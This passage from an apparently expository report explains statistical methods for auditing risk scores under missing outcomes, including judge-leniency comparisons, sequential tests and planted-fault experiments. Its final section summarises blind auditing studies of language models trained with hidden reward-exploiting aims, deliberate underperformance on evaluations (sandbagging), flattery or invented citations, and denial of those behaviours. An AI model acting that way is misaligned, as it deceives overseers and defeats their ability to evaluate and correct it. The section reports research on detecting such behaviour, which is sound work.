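The office could instead check 500 of the 10,000 returns in that range and 400 of the other 80,000 low-scored ones. This reduces the margin of error near the cut-off to about 3 points. To estimate the error rate for all low-scored returns, the analyst counts each checked return near the cut-off as 20 returns and each of the other checked returns as 200. If the tool's predictions are right, this estimate has a margin of 1.6 points, compared with 1.4 for a simple random sample.

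Random checks reveal the true outcomes only if inspectors find the errors that are there. If they miss a fifth of the errors, a true error rate of 7% will look like 5.6%, which 900 checks can't distinguish from 5%. Inspectors should also not see the risk score, since they may look less carefully at a return with a low one.

### Risks to the people checked

A random child welfare investigation can frighten a family, which makes it a heavier burden than a random tax audit. Suppose a hotline investigates 250 randomly chosen reports that its workers would have closed, and finds that 25 of the families need help. The hotline learns that roughly 6% to 14% of the reports it closes involve such families, but the other 225 families have gone through an investigation they didn't need. An agency could reduce the burden by having a second worker review the file or by checking existing records for later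 hospital visits, although either method would miss some children at risk.

In bail cases, a random check means releasing someone a judge wanted to detain. In the earlier bail example, a fault had lowered the score of 1,000 defendants from 32% to 20%, and judges detained 300 of them because of threats that weren't in the records. If the court released 50 of the 300 at random, about 30 would fail to appear. The estimate for all 1,000 defendants would then be about 32%, give or take 5 points, which is enough to expose the fault. But a court is unlikely to accept the missed hearings, and any crimes the 50 commit, when the defendants have threatened someone.

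The case for random decisions is stronger close to the cut-off. If a cut-off of 20% correctly reflects the harms of both kinds of mistake, the expected harm is the same whether or not someone whose risk is 20% is treated. An agency could therefore decide at random for people with scores between 18% and 22%, who are also the people small shifts affect most. But this reasoning only holds if the scores are about right, which is what the audit is meant to test. The agency would therefore have to start with few cases and stop if the results were bad.

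Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues' design can randomise whether the decision-maker sees the AI recommendation, without randomising the decision itself. The recommendation can affect the outcome only through the human decision. Suppose judges with and without a score each hear 1,000 similar defendants and release 700. If 140 of those released fail to appear without the score and 120 with it, the judges who saw the score must have detained about 20 more people who would have failed to appear, because random assignment gave both groups about the same number of such people. They also detained about 20 fewer who would have come back. This comparison shows whether a tool improves decisions, even though nobody knows what any detained person would have done, but it doesn't show whether a score of 32% should have been 30%.

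### Lenient and strict decision-makers

Courts often assign cases to judges more or less by chance, and some judges release many more people than others. A defendant whom a strict judge detained might have gone to a lenient judge, who would have released them and so produced an outcome. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses this variation in a method called contraction, which compares a tool with human judges without guessing any missing outcomes. It works as follows:

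1. Find the most lenient judge. Suppose that judge L heard 1,000 cases and released 900 defendants, of whom 180 failed to appear.
2. Choose a stricter judge for comparison. Judge S also heard 1,000 cases but released only 700 defendants, of whom 120 failed to appear.
3. Rank judge L's 900 released defendants by the tool's score.
4. Remove the 200 with the highest scores, as if the tool had detained them. This leaves 700, the number that judge S released.
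5. Count the recorded failures among those 700 and divide by all 1,000 cases. If there are 90, the failure rate is 9%, compared with 12% for judge S.

Judge L's choices combined with the tool's therefore led to fewer failures than judge S's choices at the same release rate. With 1,000 cases each, the 3-point difference has a margin of error of about 2.7 points.

The comparison is fair only if the two judges got similar defendants by chance. It also keeps the 100 detentions that judge L ordered, so the tool benefits from that judge's knowledge of the most obviously dangerous people. A tool working alone might have released some of those people. Contraction also can't test any release rate above 90%, because no judge released a larger share.

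An auditor can run the same procedure with the scores from two versions of a tool. If a faulty version removes 200 people of whom only 70 had failed to appear, 110 failures remain and the failure rate is 11% instead of 9%. But contraction uses only the order of the scores, so, like the AUC, it can't detect a fault that adds 2 points to every score.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) used differences in leniency between judges to study 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Each case went to whichever judge was working at the time. After the researchers accounted for the borough, courthouse, day of the week and year, the defendants' recorded characteristics appeared unrelated to the judge's leniency.

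Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, stricter judges jailed an extra 13.0% of defendants and reduced failures to appear by 18.7%. If they had jailed people in order of predicted risk, they could have achieved the same reduction by jailing an extra 6.3%. Every outcome needed for this calculation was on record, because lenient judges had released the extra people whom the algorithm would have jailed. There were no such records for people whom judges had jailed, so to estimate what would happen if the algorithm released them, the researchers had to fill in outcomes from similar defendants.

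The New York data also allow a rough check of the highest scores, which shows no large error. The algorithm predicted that 62.6% of the riskiest 1% of defendants would fail to appear. Judges released nearly half of this group, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear. The algorithm may have overstated the risk by about 6 points, or the judges may have released the safer defendants.

### Estimating the true rate from differences between judges

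Contraction does not give the true failure rate of all defendants, which an auditor needs in order to check calibration. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, treat the judge as an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects whether an outcome is recorded but is otherwise unrelated to it. Let Z identify the judge, with D again standing for release and Y for a recorded failure to appear. For defendants with the same record X, the true rate under their assumptions is

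Cov(DY, Z | X) / Cov(D, Z | X).

With two judges, this is the difference in recorded failures divided by the difference in releases. In the contraction example, judge L released 20 percentage points more of the defendants than judge S and recorded 6 points more failures. If all the defendants have the same record, the formula gives 6/20, or 30%.

That can't be right, because 180 of judge L's 1,000 defendants failed to appear and 100 stayed in jail, so the true rate can't be higher than 28% even if all 100 would have failed. The formula went wrong because it assumes that the extra people judge L released were no riskier than other defendants with the same record. If both judges detain the people who seem most dangerous, the extra people will be riskier than average. Chen and colleagues call the assumptions needed for an exact answer overly strong, and also derive ranges that are valid without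 them.

Judges may differ in skill as well as strictness. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* (2026) gives an example of judges deciding whether people were negligent. For every 600 negligent and 400 careful people, one judge finds 570 of the negligent and 20 of the careful liable. Another finds 330 of the negligent and 180 of the careful liable. The first judge finds more people liable overall, 59% against 51%, but far fewer of the careful ones. If the most lenient bail judge were also unusually good at spotting who would flee, some of the tool's apparent advantage under contraction would come from that judge's skill. Kleinberg and colleagues looked for this in New York and found evidence against it.

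These methods are of little use where cases aren't assigned to decision-makers at random. At a child abuse hotline, for example, the night shift may receive different kinds of calls than the day shift does. The methods also fail if every decision-maker follows the same rule, because then no one releases the people others would detain.

### Best and worst cases

An auditor who can't collect missing outcomes can still calculate how much they could change the result. In the bail example, the true rate for all 1,000 defendants could be anywhere from 14% to 44%, depending on what the 300 detained defendants would have done if released. The auditor could therefore reject a score of 50%, but couldn't tell from these data that 20% is wrong and 32% is correct.

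The auditor can narrow the range by limiting how different the detained defendants could be. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, limits the odds of the outcome. For people with the same record, the odds among unseen cases may be at most Γ times the odds among recorded ones, and at least 1/Γ times. If the recorded rate is *p*, the unseen rate lies between

p / (p + Γ(1 − p)) and Γp / (1 − p + Γp).

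With the released defendants' failure rate of 20%, this gives:

| Γ | Failure rate among the 300 detained | Failure rate among all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 11% to 33% | 17% to 24% |
| 6 | 4% to 60% | 15% to 32% |
| No limit | 0% to 100% | 14% to 44% |

The true rate among the detained defendants was 60%. An auditor who assumed a Γ of 2 would reject the correct score of 32% and accept the faulty one. The auditor would accept the correct score only with a Γ of at least 6, and nothing in the court's records indicates that 6 is the right number. Mansouri says the limit has to come from knowledge of the field or from additional outcomes.

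More data of the same kind would not solve this. When Mansouri increased the sample in simulations from 1,000 to 100,000 cases, the range for a model's worst errors narrowed from 0.614 to 0.147, on a scale from 0 to 1. But the missing outcomes accounted for 0.095 of the width at every sample size.

### Comparing two versions despite the missing outcomes

Suppose an agency knows the outcomes of 700 of 1,000 cases. The current version of its tool misclassified 200 of the 700, and a new version would have misclassified 120. If each version could be wrong about anywhere from none to all of the other 300 cases, the current version makes 200 to 500 errors in total and the new one makes 120 to 420. These ranges overlap, so the agency can't tell from these ranges alone which version is better.

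But the missing outcomes are the same for both versions, and a replay shows where the versions disagree. If they disagree about 50 of the unseen cases, then at worst the current version is right about all 50, and the new version would still make 30 fewer errors in total.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* develops this reasoning into a general test. The test fills in each missing outcome with the current rule's prediction, which is the assumption most favorable to that rule. It then looks for another rule that makes fewer errors in each of two groups without widening the gap between their selection rates. The paper also shows how to replace a rule that fails the test with a single rule that is better whatever the missing outcomes are.

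The result covers yes-or-no outcomes and counts all errors equally, whereas a cut-off of 20% gives more weight to missed cases. It also requires some recorded outcomes of both kinds, yes and no, for every type of case, so it would not cover defendants whom judges never release. The paper is theoretical, and its authors are still working on applications to real data.

Mansouri used real data from the lender LendingClub, which received 390,644 applications in 2012. The outcomes of 53,367 loans are known. He compared three models by their average error on the worst-predicted 5% of cases. On the accepted loans, a model that gave extra weight to defaults did best. When he estimated the errors for all applicants, assuming that rejected applicants would have repaid as often as accepted ones with the same recorded details, the same model did worst. LendingClub had issued no loans to applicants with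 credit scores below 660, who made up nearly half the total, so the estimates for that group are extrapolations.

To test the method, Mansouri took the loans with known outcomes and hid about 55% of the outcomes in 20 different ways, with a Γ of 3. Each time, he compared the three models in pairs at two levels of severity. When he assumed that the hidden outcomes resembled the visible ones, he reached a verdict in all 120 comparisons, but 16 verdicts were wrong. When he used the correct Γ of 3 and looked at the worst 5% of errors, he reached a verdict in 37 of 60 comparisons, all correct, and left the other 23 undecided.

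### Which outcomes to collect first

Some missing outcomes exist but are in someone else's records. Mansouri's example is a hospital that doesn't know what happened to patients who later received care elsewhere. If the hospital can afford to trace only some of them, it should start with those whose outcomes would narrow the range most for the money. Leaving out a constant, his measure of an outcome's value is

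s × |d| / κ,

where *s* is the width of the range allowed for the patient's risk, *d* is the difference in the model's error between the two possible outcomes, and κ is the cost of finding out.

Suppose the hospital measures error as the squared difference between the score and the outcome, which is 0 if the patient stays well and 1 otherwise. For a patient scored at 50%, the error is 0.25 either way, so the hospital learns nothing about the model's error by finding out what happened. For a patient scored at 10%, the error is 0.01 if the patient stays well and 0.81 otherwise. By this measure, hospitals should usually trace patients with scores well away from 50%, although they may be inclined to trace those with scores close to it.

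In a test on the LendingClub loans, Mansouri found that revealing about 16% of the hidden outcomes in this order removed 61% of the uncertainty that the missing outcomes caused about large errors. Revealing the same number at random removed 16%. These figures are medians from one data set, and the gain would be smaller if the missing information were spread more evenly.

The best order depends on what the auditor wants to know. An auditor checking the average score needs only the overall outcome rate, so *d* is the same for everyone. With a Γ of 2, the range for an unseen patient is 33 points wide if half of similar recorded patients had the outcome, but only 7 points if 5% did. If tracing costs the same for everyone, this auditor should start with patients whose risk is close to 50%.

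Unlike random checks, targeted collection doesn't trace a random sample of patients, so the traced patients don't represent those the hospital didn't trace, and the result still depends on the chosen Γ. Tracing also can't recover an outcome that never happened, such as a detained defendant's return to court.

### Agreement among experts

If experienced staff nearly always make the same decision about a certain kind of case, an auditor might treat their decision as the missing outcome. This could help where other methods fail, such as when every call worker closes a certain kind of report and there is no colleague whose investigations would show what happened to the families.

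Usually only one worker has decided each case, so the records do not directly show whether workers agree. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) estimate agreement by training a model to predict the workers' decisions. They select the cases in which the model predicts one decision with high probability, for example at least 95%, and calculate how each prediction would change if one worker's past decisions counted slightly more. If a prediction depends heavily on one or two workers, it may reflect their habits rather than a consensus, so the researchers exclude the case. For the remaining cases, they replace the recorded outcome with the predicted consensus.

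The method partly avoids the problem of staff seeing information that the records lack. If such information often changed the decision for a certain kind of case, the model could not predict the decision with 95% probability, so those cases would not qualify.

De-Arteaga and colleagues tested the method on child maltreatment reports. Call workers consistently treated some cases as high-risk that a model trained to predict removal from home did not. Using the workers' agreement made the model significantly more precise for these cases. A family may need help even if the county will never remove the child, so the workers may well have recognised a risk that the recorded outcome doesn't measure.

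In an earlier paper, De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using the same idea for evaluation when it is unclear whether the experts are right. If call workers close 98% of a certain kind of report, and an update raises the number of such reports in the high category from 10 to 200, an auditor can see this and ask why without waiting two years for outcomes. But staff mostly agree about clear cases, which tend to be far from the cut-off. A shift of 2 points mainly changes the category of borderline cases, on which staff agree less often.

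Agreement is also misleading when experts share a bias. Suppose nearly all call workers investigate families from one poor neighbourhood, although only 20% of those families need help. An auditor who used the workers' decisions as outcomes would conclude that a correct score of 20% was far too low. Retraining the tool on those decisions would build in the bias. De-Arteaga and colleagues stress that the decisions alone can't show whether a shared belief is correct.

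One suggested check is to compare how often the model of staff decisions selects people from different groups. A large gap is a warning sign, but it could also reflect a real difference in risk. The method is less vulnerable to weaker biases because it counts staff as agreeing only when the rate is close to 0% or 100%. If workers investigate 70% of reports about one group and 40% of similar reports about another, neither rate counts as agreement.

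### Testing continuously

Random checks and follow-up produce outcomes a few at a time, and an auditor will want to look at them as they arrive. Repeating an ordinary test at each look makes a false alarm more likely. If the score is right and the auditor applies a 5% test ten times as the data accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%, and it keeps rising with further tests.

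A sequential test keeps the total risk at 5% however often the auditor looks. One way to construct such a test is to place imaginary bets against the score. Suppose a tool gives everyone in a band 35%, and the auditor suspects that the true rate is 37%. The auditor starts with $1 and, after each outcome, multiplies the money by

37/35 if the outcome occurred, or 63/65 if it did not.

If 35% is correct, the bet is fair, because 0.35 × 37/35 + 0.65 × 63/65 = 1. The money then does not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check after every outcome and raise an alarm if the money reaches $20. In 2023, Chugg and colleagues adapted this approach to audit the fairness of models already in use.

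If the true rate is higher than 35%, the money tends to grow, and it grows faster the larger the gap. The following averages assume that the auditor bets on exactly the right rate:

| True rate | Average number of outcomes before an alarm |
|---|---|
| 55% | About 40 |
| 43% | About 230 |
| 37% | About 3,500 |

Reducing the gap from 8 points to 2 makes the wait about 15 times as long, similar to the increase in the earlier sample-size formula. The sequential test allows auditors to check the results at any time, but it can need more outcomes than a single planned test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 37% when testing for a rate above 35%, the single test needs about 3,500 outcomes and the sequential test about 5,000. However, half the time the sequential test detects that rate within about 2,600 outcomes, and it detects a large fault much sooner.

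The auditor also has to choose the size of the bet. If the tool claims a rate of 35% and the true rate is 37%, an auditor who bets on 43% tends to lose money, and the alarm may never sound even though the claimed rate is too low. Practical methods therefore adjust the bets according to the outcomes so far.

A fault also takes longer to detect if it begins after a long period of correct scores. After 5,000 outcomes at the correct rate of 35%, an auditor who bets on 37% will typically have about one cent left. Once the fault begins, that auditor will need more than twice as many outcomes to reach $20 as someone starting afresh. Auditors who expect a tool to break at some unknown time can restart the test at intervals, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

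A sequential test doesn't solve the problems of selective labels or slow outcomes. If an agency records outcomes only for people it released, the test can detect errors only for those people. If each outcome takes two years to observe, even a 20-point error, which takes only 40 outcomes to detect, will go unnoticed for two years.

### Comparing the methods

The smallest shifts in this table come from the examples above. They assume the usual 5% false-alarm rate and, where the sample is fixed, an 80% chance of detection.

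| Method | Main assumptions | Delay | Main cost | Smallest shift it can find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random checks | Chance chooses the cases, and inspectors find the truth | The length of a check, or the wait for an outcome | Needless investigations or dangerous releases | About 2 points on average from 900 low-scored returns; about 11 points from 100 just below the cut-off |
| Contraction | Chance assigns cases to judges, who differ in leniency | The wait for outcomes | Analysis of existing records | Misses any shift that preserves the order; otherwise about 4 points in the failure rate with 1,000 cases per judge |
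| Best and worst cases | None, or a limit on how unusual the unseen cases are | The wait for outcomes | Analysis of existing records | With 30% of outcomes missing and no limit, a correct score of 32% could fall by 18 points or rise by 12 unnoticed |
| Expert agreement | Experts who agree are right | Almost none | Analysis of past decisions | Large errors in clear cases |
| Sequential test | The outcomes come from a sound sample | Shorter for larger shifts, plus the wait for outcomes | Continuous record-keeping | 2 points after about 3,500 outcomes, if the auditor bets on the right rate |

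An agency that has already replayed its cases can check an update more efficiently by investigating the cases it moved. In the earlier replay of 10,000 cases, an update moved 160 into the high category. With a cut-off of 20%, the move was justified on average if more than 20% of those cases have the outcome. A random sample of 1,000 cases would include only about 16 of them, so the estimate of their outcome rate would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Investigating all 160 reduces the margin to about 6 points and requires less than a sixth as many investigations.

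## Experiments that plant a fault and test whether an audit finds it

*KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) gives three reasons an audit can report no problem: the fault may be absent, the test may have examined the wrong features, or the group may have been too small for the test to detect anything. The printed result looks the same in all three cases.

Experimenters can test an audit by putting an error of known size into some copies of a data set, leaving other copies unchanged, and running the audit on all of them. The false-alarm rate is the share of unchanged copies that the audit flags, and the detection rate is the share of altered copies that it flags. Repeating the experiment with more cases shows whether the audit missed a fault because it had too few cases.

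For example, suppose an auditor checks calibration in a band where everyone scores 35%, using the usual 5% test. The earlier sample-size reasoning gives these chances of an alarm:

| Planted fault | 450 people | 4,500 people | 45,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Scores 2 points too low for everyone | 15% | 80% | Nearly 100% |
| Scores 2 points too low for half the band and 2 too high for the other half | 5% | 5% | 5% |

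More data solves the problem in the second row but not the one in the third, where the auditor has to divide the band in the right way. An auditor whose audit of 450 real cases raises no alarm can't tell which row applies.

### Synthetic patients with a known disparity

For each of 16 diseases, Roy and colleagues generated records of 12,000 patients with each of three random seeds, for 48 runs in total. Each patient had 15 social and demographic characteristics, such as race, income and type of insurance. To plant a fault in the model, the researchers first set the outcomes and then inflated some of the medical inputs for a disadvantaged group, so the group's scores became wrong although its true risk had not changed. In another version, they instead reversed about 40% of the recorded outcomes of uninsured patients.

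The audit compares two groups' error rates. It takes the gap in the share of people with the outcome whom the model rates as high risk, and the gap in the share of people without the outcome whom it rates as high risk, and reports the larger of the two. The first share depends only on patients who have the outcome, so a group of 300 may supply just a few dozen useful cases. The smallest gap the audit can detect 80% of the time is roughly

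2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n),

where n is the number of patients with the outcome in the smallest group and p is the rate being compared, which the researchers set at 0.3.

The smallest age group had about 30 patients with the outcome, so the audit could reliably detect only gaps of 33 points or more. The actual gap between age groups averaged 11 points and was not statistically significant in any of the 16 diseases, which is almost no evidence about whether age matters. The gap between racial groups was 27 points and was significant in 11 diseases. The gap between patients with and without secure access to food was smaller, at 18.5 points, but was significant in all 16. The smallest racial group had about 9 patients with the outcome, compared with 123 for food security.

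Detecting small gaps takes far larger groups. In a simulation of a 5-point gap, the detection rate was 9% with 500 patients in each group, 45% with 4,000, 73% with 8,000 and 88% with 12,000. The paper's text gives 8,000 as enough for 80% detection, which is slightly optimistic. The median group in the synthetic data had 308 patients, so for most groups, an audit would miss a 5-point gap nearly every time.

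### An audit aimed at the wrong inputs

Another part of the KAISEN audit is meant to find the cause of a gap. It replaces suspect inputs for the disadvantaged patients with values from a reference group and measures how far their scores move. It also measures whether scores differ more from recorded outcomes for these patients than for others. The audit compares both results with those from a matched copy that has no planted fault, then attributes the gap to the model or to the outcome records, or reports no material disparity.

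When Roy and colleagues gave the audit the correct suspect inputs, it produced the right result in all 144 cases. When they gave it unrelated inputs, it missed the planted model fault in all 48 runs. It reported no material disparity in 36 of those runs and identified the outcome records as the problem in the other 12, which would have led investigators to check the records instead of the model. The output did not indicate that the inputs were wrong.

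In 48 runs, the researchers also planted faults in both the model and the records. The audit can report only one cause, so it attributed the problem to the model in 21 of these runs and to the records in the other 27.

### Watching for a fault that begins later

Roy and colleagues' last test concerned a fault that starts after a model has gone into use. A monitor calculates the gap in error rates for each successive batch of 1,200 patients and keeps a running total:

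new total = max(0, old total + gap − usual gap − 0.005).

The total stays near zero while gaps are close to the usual one, but a lasting rise makes it grow until it sets off an alarm. The alarm level averaged 0.31. At that level, if the gap rises from its usual 0.20 to 0.40, each batch adds 0.195 to the total and the alarm comes with the second batch. A rise to 0.25 adds only 0.045 per batch, so the alarm comes with the seventh, after 8,400 patients.

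The planted fault gradually lowered the scores of disadvantaged patients who had the outcome by 0.9, which is very large because the paper defines scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Even so, the monitor detected it in only 40 of 48 runs, after an average of 2.5 batches. It also gave 27 false alarms before the fault began, or about one per 21 batches. A lower alarm level gave 41 detections and 59 false alarms, and a higher one gave 38 and 11.

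The errors clustered by random seed. All 27 false alarms came from one seed, and 7 of the 8 missed faults came from another. An alarm level that works well for one hospital's patients may therefore work badly for another's. The clustering also means that the 48 runs are closer to three independent trials than to 48, so the detection rate of 40 in 48 is much less certain than it looks.

### Searching for the place where a model is wrong

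In practice, nobody tells the auditor which group to examine, and there are too many combinations of traits such as age, sex and diagnosis to test them all. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a search that uses outcomes to group the cases.

The search begins with a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each use a series of questions to sort cases into end groups. The researchers train the trees to predict the outcome and count two cases as similar if many trees put them in the same end group. Features that don't help predict the outcome therefore have little influence on similarity. The researchers then link each case to the 30 or so most similar ones and use software to divide the resulting network into clusters, which they call pockets. They also create a second set of pockets, giving more weight to features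 with a strong straight-line relationship to the outcome.

The researchers then use a separate sample to compare each pocket's average score with its outcome rate. The sample must be separate because any search will find pockets that look wrong by chance, and these would look wrong again if tested on the same cases. The researchers adjust for the number of pockets they test, and they report a pocket as untested if it has fewer than 100 cases or too few expected outcomes.

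To test the search, Modenesi and colleagues planted errors in simulated data. In the scenarios most like risk scoring, 50,000 cases had an outcome rate of 8%, and the error affected scores in a region containing a fifth of the cases. The researchers measured success with the F1 score, which is 1 if the audit flags exactly the affected cases and falls with each case it misses or wrongly flags. If 3,000 audited cases carry the error, flagging 2,800 of them and 700 others gives an F1 score of 0.86, while flagging 600 of them and 700 others gives 0.28.

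The table compares the pocket search with a rival that looks for patterns in one model's own past errors.

| Where the error was | 5 points: pockets | 5 points: rival | 10 points: pockets | 10 points: rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases picked out by a feature that predicts the outcome | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| The same kind of design, with cases clustered in 150 units such as hospitals | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
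| Too high in half the region, too low in the other half | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| One end of a feature that is risky at both ends | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.86 |
| Cases picked out by a feature unrelated to the outcome | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.85 |

The third row is the most encouraging, because an ordinary calibration check rarely catches opposite errors. In such scenarios, a check of the overall average raised an alarm in at most 0.7% of runs. The result in the last row follows from the design. If a fault affects everyone whose records come from a particular office, and the office is unrelated to risk, the search scatters those people across many pockets.

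A larger error was not always easier to locate. The score in the first row falls slightly with the larger error, from 0.87 to 0.84. This is probably because a 10-point error can lead the audit to flag a pocket where only a few cases are affected, and all the unaffected cases in that pocket then count as wrongly flagged.

With no planted error, the audit raised a false alarm in 3% to 5% of runs when cases were independent, and in 9.1% (41 of 450) when cases were clustered in 150 units of unequal size. The higher rate matters for the researchers' audit of APACHE IVa, a widely used score for the risk of dying in hospital after admission to intensive care. They found that the score overestimated deaths in two of the three pockets they could test. In one of these, a pocket of low-risk patients, it predicted that 5.4% would die, and 2.4% did. Only this finding would hold at the stricter level that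 the simulations suggest for clustered data.

Modenesi and colleagues didn't plant errors as small as 2 points in these scenarios. An audit might detect a 2-point error if the pocket exactly matched the region with the error, since 3,000 cases with an outcome rate of 8% give a standard error of about half a point. But if only half the cases in a pocket of that size carry the error, the average error is 1 point, or two standard errors, which is too small to detect once the audit corrects for testing several pockets.

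### Auditors who get less data or altered data

An outside auditor may have to work with whatever the institution releases. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) measured how this affects a very simple audit that estimates how differently a model treats two racial groups. They trained one model to predict reoffending, using the records of 25,835 people on parole in Georgia, and another to predict public health insurance coverage, using the records of 221,702 people in New York. They used an audit of all the held-out records as the reference.

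The models' own racial gaps were fairly small, so the researchers also created a large one by relabelling 95% of the people with a positive prediction as members of the disadvantaged group and the rest as members of the other. No software fault would produce this pattern, but it is a demanding check on the data, because an auditor who misses a gap this large would miss almost any smaller one.

Small samples sometimes reversed a small gap. In the parole data, the model predicted reoffending more often for Black people, by 7 percentage points. More than 10% of the estimates from samples of 1,000, and 25% of those from samples of 500, reversed this gap. These rates are higher than an auditor with one sample should expect. The model predicts reoffending for about 70% of people, so the standard error of the gap in a sample of 1,000 is about 3 points. Chance alone should then reverse a 7-point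 gap roughly 1% of the time. The researchers also resampled each sample and retrained the model on different people, which probably explains the additional reversals. Samples of these sizes almost never hid or reversed the very large gap.

Missing inputs are harder to guard against. If an auditor runs the model on records that lack an important input, the estimate of a large gap shrinks towards zero, and the auditor may conclude that there is no gap. Removing values only from the disadvantaged group's records made a fair model look biased and a very biased one look slightly less biased. Auditors can see missing values in the columns they have, but they can't tell that a whole column is missing unless they know the model's full list of inputs. The audit result still looks normal, as it did with KAISEN's wrongly chosen inputs.

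The worst results came from synthetic data, artificial records that imitate the statistics of real ones and that an institution might release to protect people's privacy. In records from PrivBayes, one of the four generators tested, treatment appeared equal whether the true gap was small or very large. Records from the other three also understated the gaps.

Tables of counts worked much better. An auditor needs only the number of correct and incorrect predictions for each group, and the institution can protect privacy by adding random noise to each number. A setting called ε controls the strength of the protection, and the noise changes each count by an average of 1/ε people. At an ε of 0.5, that is about two people, which hardly matters even in a sample of 1,000. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used only such counts, without noise, to compare how a childcare benefit fraud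 model had treated men and women, and its analysis served as evidence in legal proceedings. But someone has to choose which groups to count in advance, so an auditor can't use the counts to search for problems in groups that no one thought to check.

Zaccour and colleagues also tested auditors who had the records but no access to the model, so they trained a copy of it. The copy gave reliable estimates of the gap if the auditor had enough data, which in the parole case meant about 160% more. This works only for group averages, because retraining changes individual scores.

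### Detecting an unrepresentative training set

In an earlier paper, *Black-Box Audits for Group Distribution Shifts*, Juarez, Yeom and Fredrikson (2022) planted the fault in a model's training data. They tested whether an outsider who could only send cases to the model could tell that its developers had trained it on too few members of one group.

The auditor trains comparison models on data with the right mix of people. The auditor then trains another model to tell the audited model from a comparison model by their accuracy on batches of test cases. If this model succeeds more often with one group's cases than with the other's, the audited model probably learned from a different mix. To set the alarm level, the auditor runs the same procedure many times on models trained on the right mix and chooses the level that only 10% of them exceed, which makes the false-alarm rate 10%.

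The right mix was half and half. The table shows how often the test detected a departure from that mix when men were the larger group in a model that predicted income, or when white patients were the larger group in a model that set drug doses.

| Larger group's share of the training data | Income model | Drug-dose model |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 100% |
| 90% | 80% | 82% |
| 80% | 41% | 38% |
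| 70% | 24% | 24% |
| 60% | 15% | 12% |

At a share of 60%, the test detected the fault only slightly more often than it raised false alarms. It was still far better than checking whether the income model was less accurate for women, which detected only 10% of the models trained on no women.

Detection also varied greatly with the type of model. In a variant of the income experiment, the test detected the wrong mix of men and women in 68% of models built with gradient boosting (which combines many small decision trees), 40% of neural networks and 10% of single decision trees. When the training data came from the wrong state instead, the test detected the fault in 92% of single decision trees. The test relies on models being more accurate on cases close to those they were trained on, which was true of the decision trees in the second experiment but not in the first. An institution therefore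 can't assume that a detection rate measured on one type of model, or one kind of fault, will apply to another.

A positive result doesn't prove that any score is wrong. When 80% of the patients in the training data were white, the drug-dose model was no less accurate for Asian patients, yet the test gave a positive result 38% of the time.

### Blind tests on language models

Researchers have also run blind tests in which one team trains a language model to have a hidden behaviour and others try to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden aim of exploiting flaws in the way its developers reward it. Three teams found the aim, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

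*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a test with models that deliberately underperform when someone evaluates them. The auditors didn't know which models did this. The rules let them compare each model only with a small model they knew to be harmless, not with its original version or the other suspects. Sheshadri and colleagues report that sending queries to the models was not enough to identify the underperforming ones. The rules suit an outside evaluator who receives a single unfamiliar model. An institution that has kept its old version and its stored cases is in a much better position because it can replay those cases and compare the new version with the old, which the rules prohibited.

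Human teams can't repeat a test once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent. They built 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or favouring Russian interests. They also trained each model not to admit to its behaviour. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every investigation with up to ten guesses about the model's behaviour.

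The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of investigations using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool let the target continue raw text outside the usual chat format, from various openings written by another model. Tools that inspect a model's internal workings helped with some models but never did as well as the best tools that only send prompts. One method, which alters the model's internal signals to make it more honest, lowered success to 22.3%, partly because the models then reported faults they didn't have.

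The agent's success depended as much on how the researchers had planted the behaviour as on the tools. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of investigations of the easiest type of model and 22.2% of the hardest. These rates don't measure false alarms, because an investigation counted as a success even if the agent made nine wrong guesses and one right one.

None of these hidden behaviours is a small score shift. In the closest case, a model gives only positive feedback to researchers at one company and treats everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by talking to the model, but it succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 investigations of two versions when it had a tool that made the model write the user's side of the chat. The model had been trained on conversations in which users mentioned their employer, so the users it invented did too, which gave the agent a clue.

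A small shift in a risk rater might leave no such clue. Suppose a model labels one group's patients "urgent" in 84% of runs and otherwise identical patients from another group in 80%. Each answer would look reasonable on its own. An auditor would need about 1,400 answers for each group to detect the difference 80% of the time, and would first have to suspect that the model treats those groups differently. None of these blind tests included a shift of that kind, so their success rates don't measure how often auditors would find one.

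### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

Most of the planted faults were larger than the small shifts that are hardest to find. Modenesi and colleagues added 5 or 10 points to scores for an outcome with a rate of 8%, whereas OxRec's wrong drug weight moved a score of 50% by less than 2 points. Some real faults are also large, such as OxRec's swapped formulas, and the experiments are a better guide to those.

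Whether an audit finds a fault depends on where the fault is as well as how large it is. OxRec's swap depended on whether someone had been detained, and the Allegheny County fault erased family histories. Detention and family history both help to predict the outcome, so a pocket search would have had a fair chance of isolating the affected people. It would do worse with a fault in one office's data feed. Most experiments also plant only one fault at a time, but real faults can mask one another, as two of OxRec's did for people with short detentions.

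Researchers who design an audit also choose the faults used to test it, and they may favour faults it can find. Modenesi and colleagues' results are more credible because they include the scenarios in which their method did worse than the alternatives. Results would be more credible still if someone else chose the faults.

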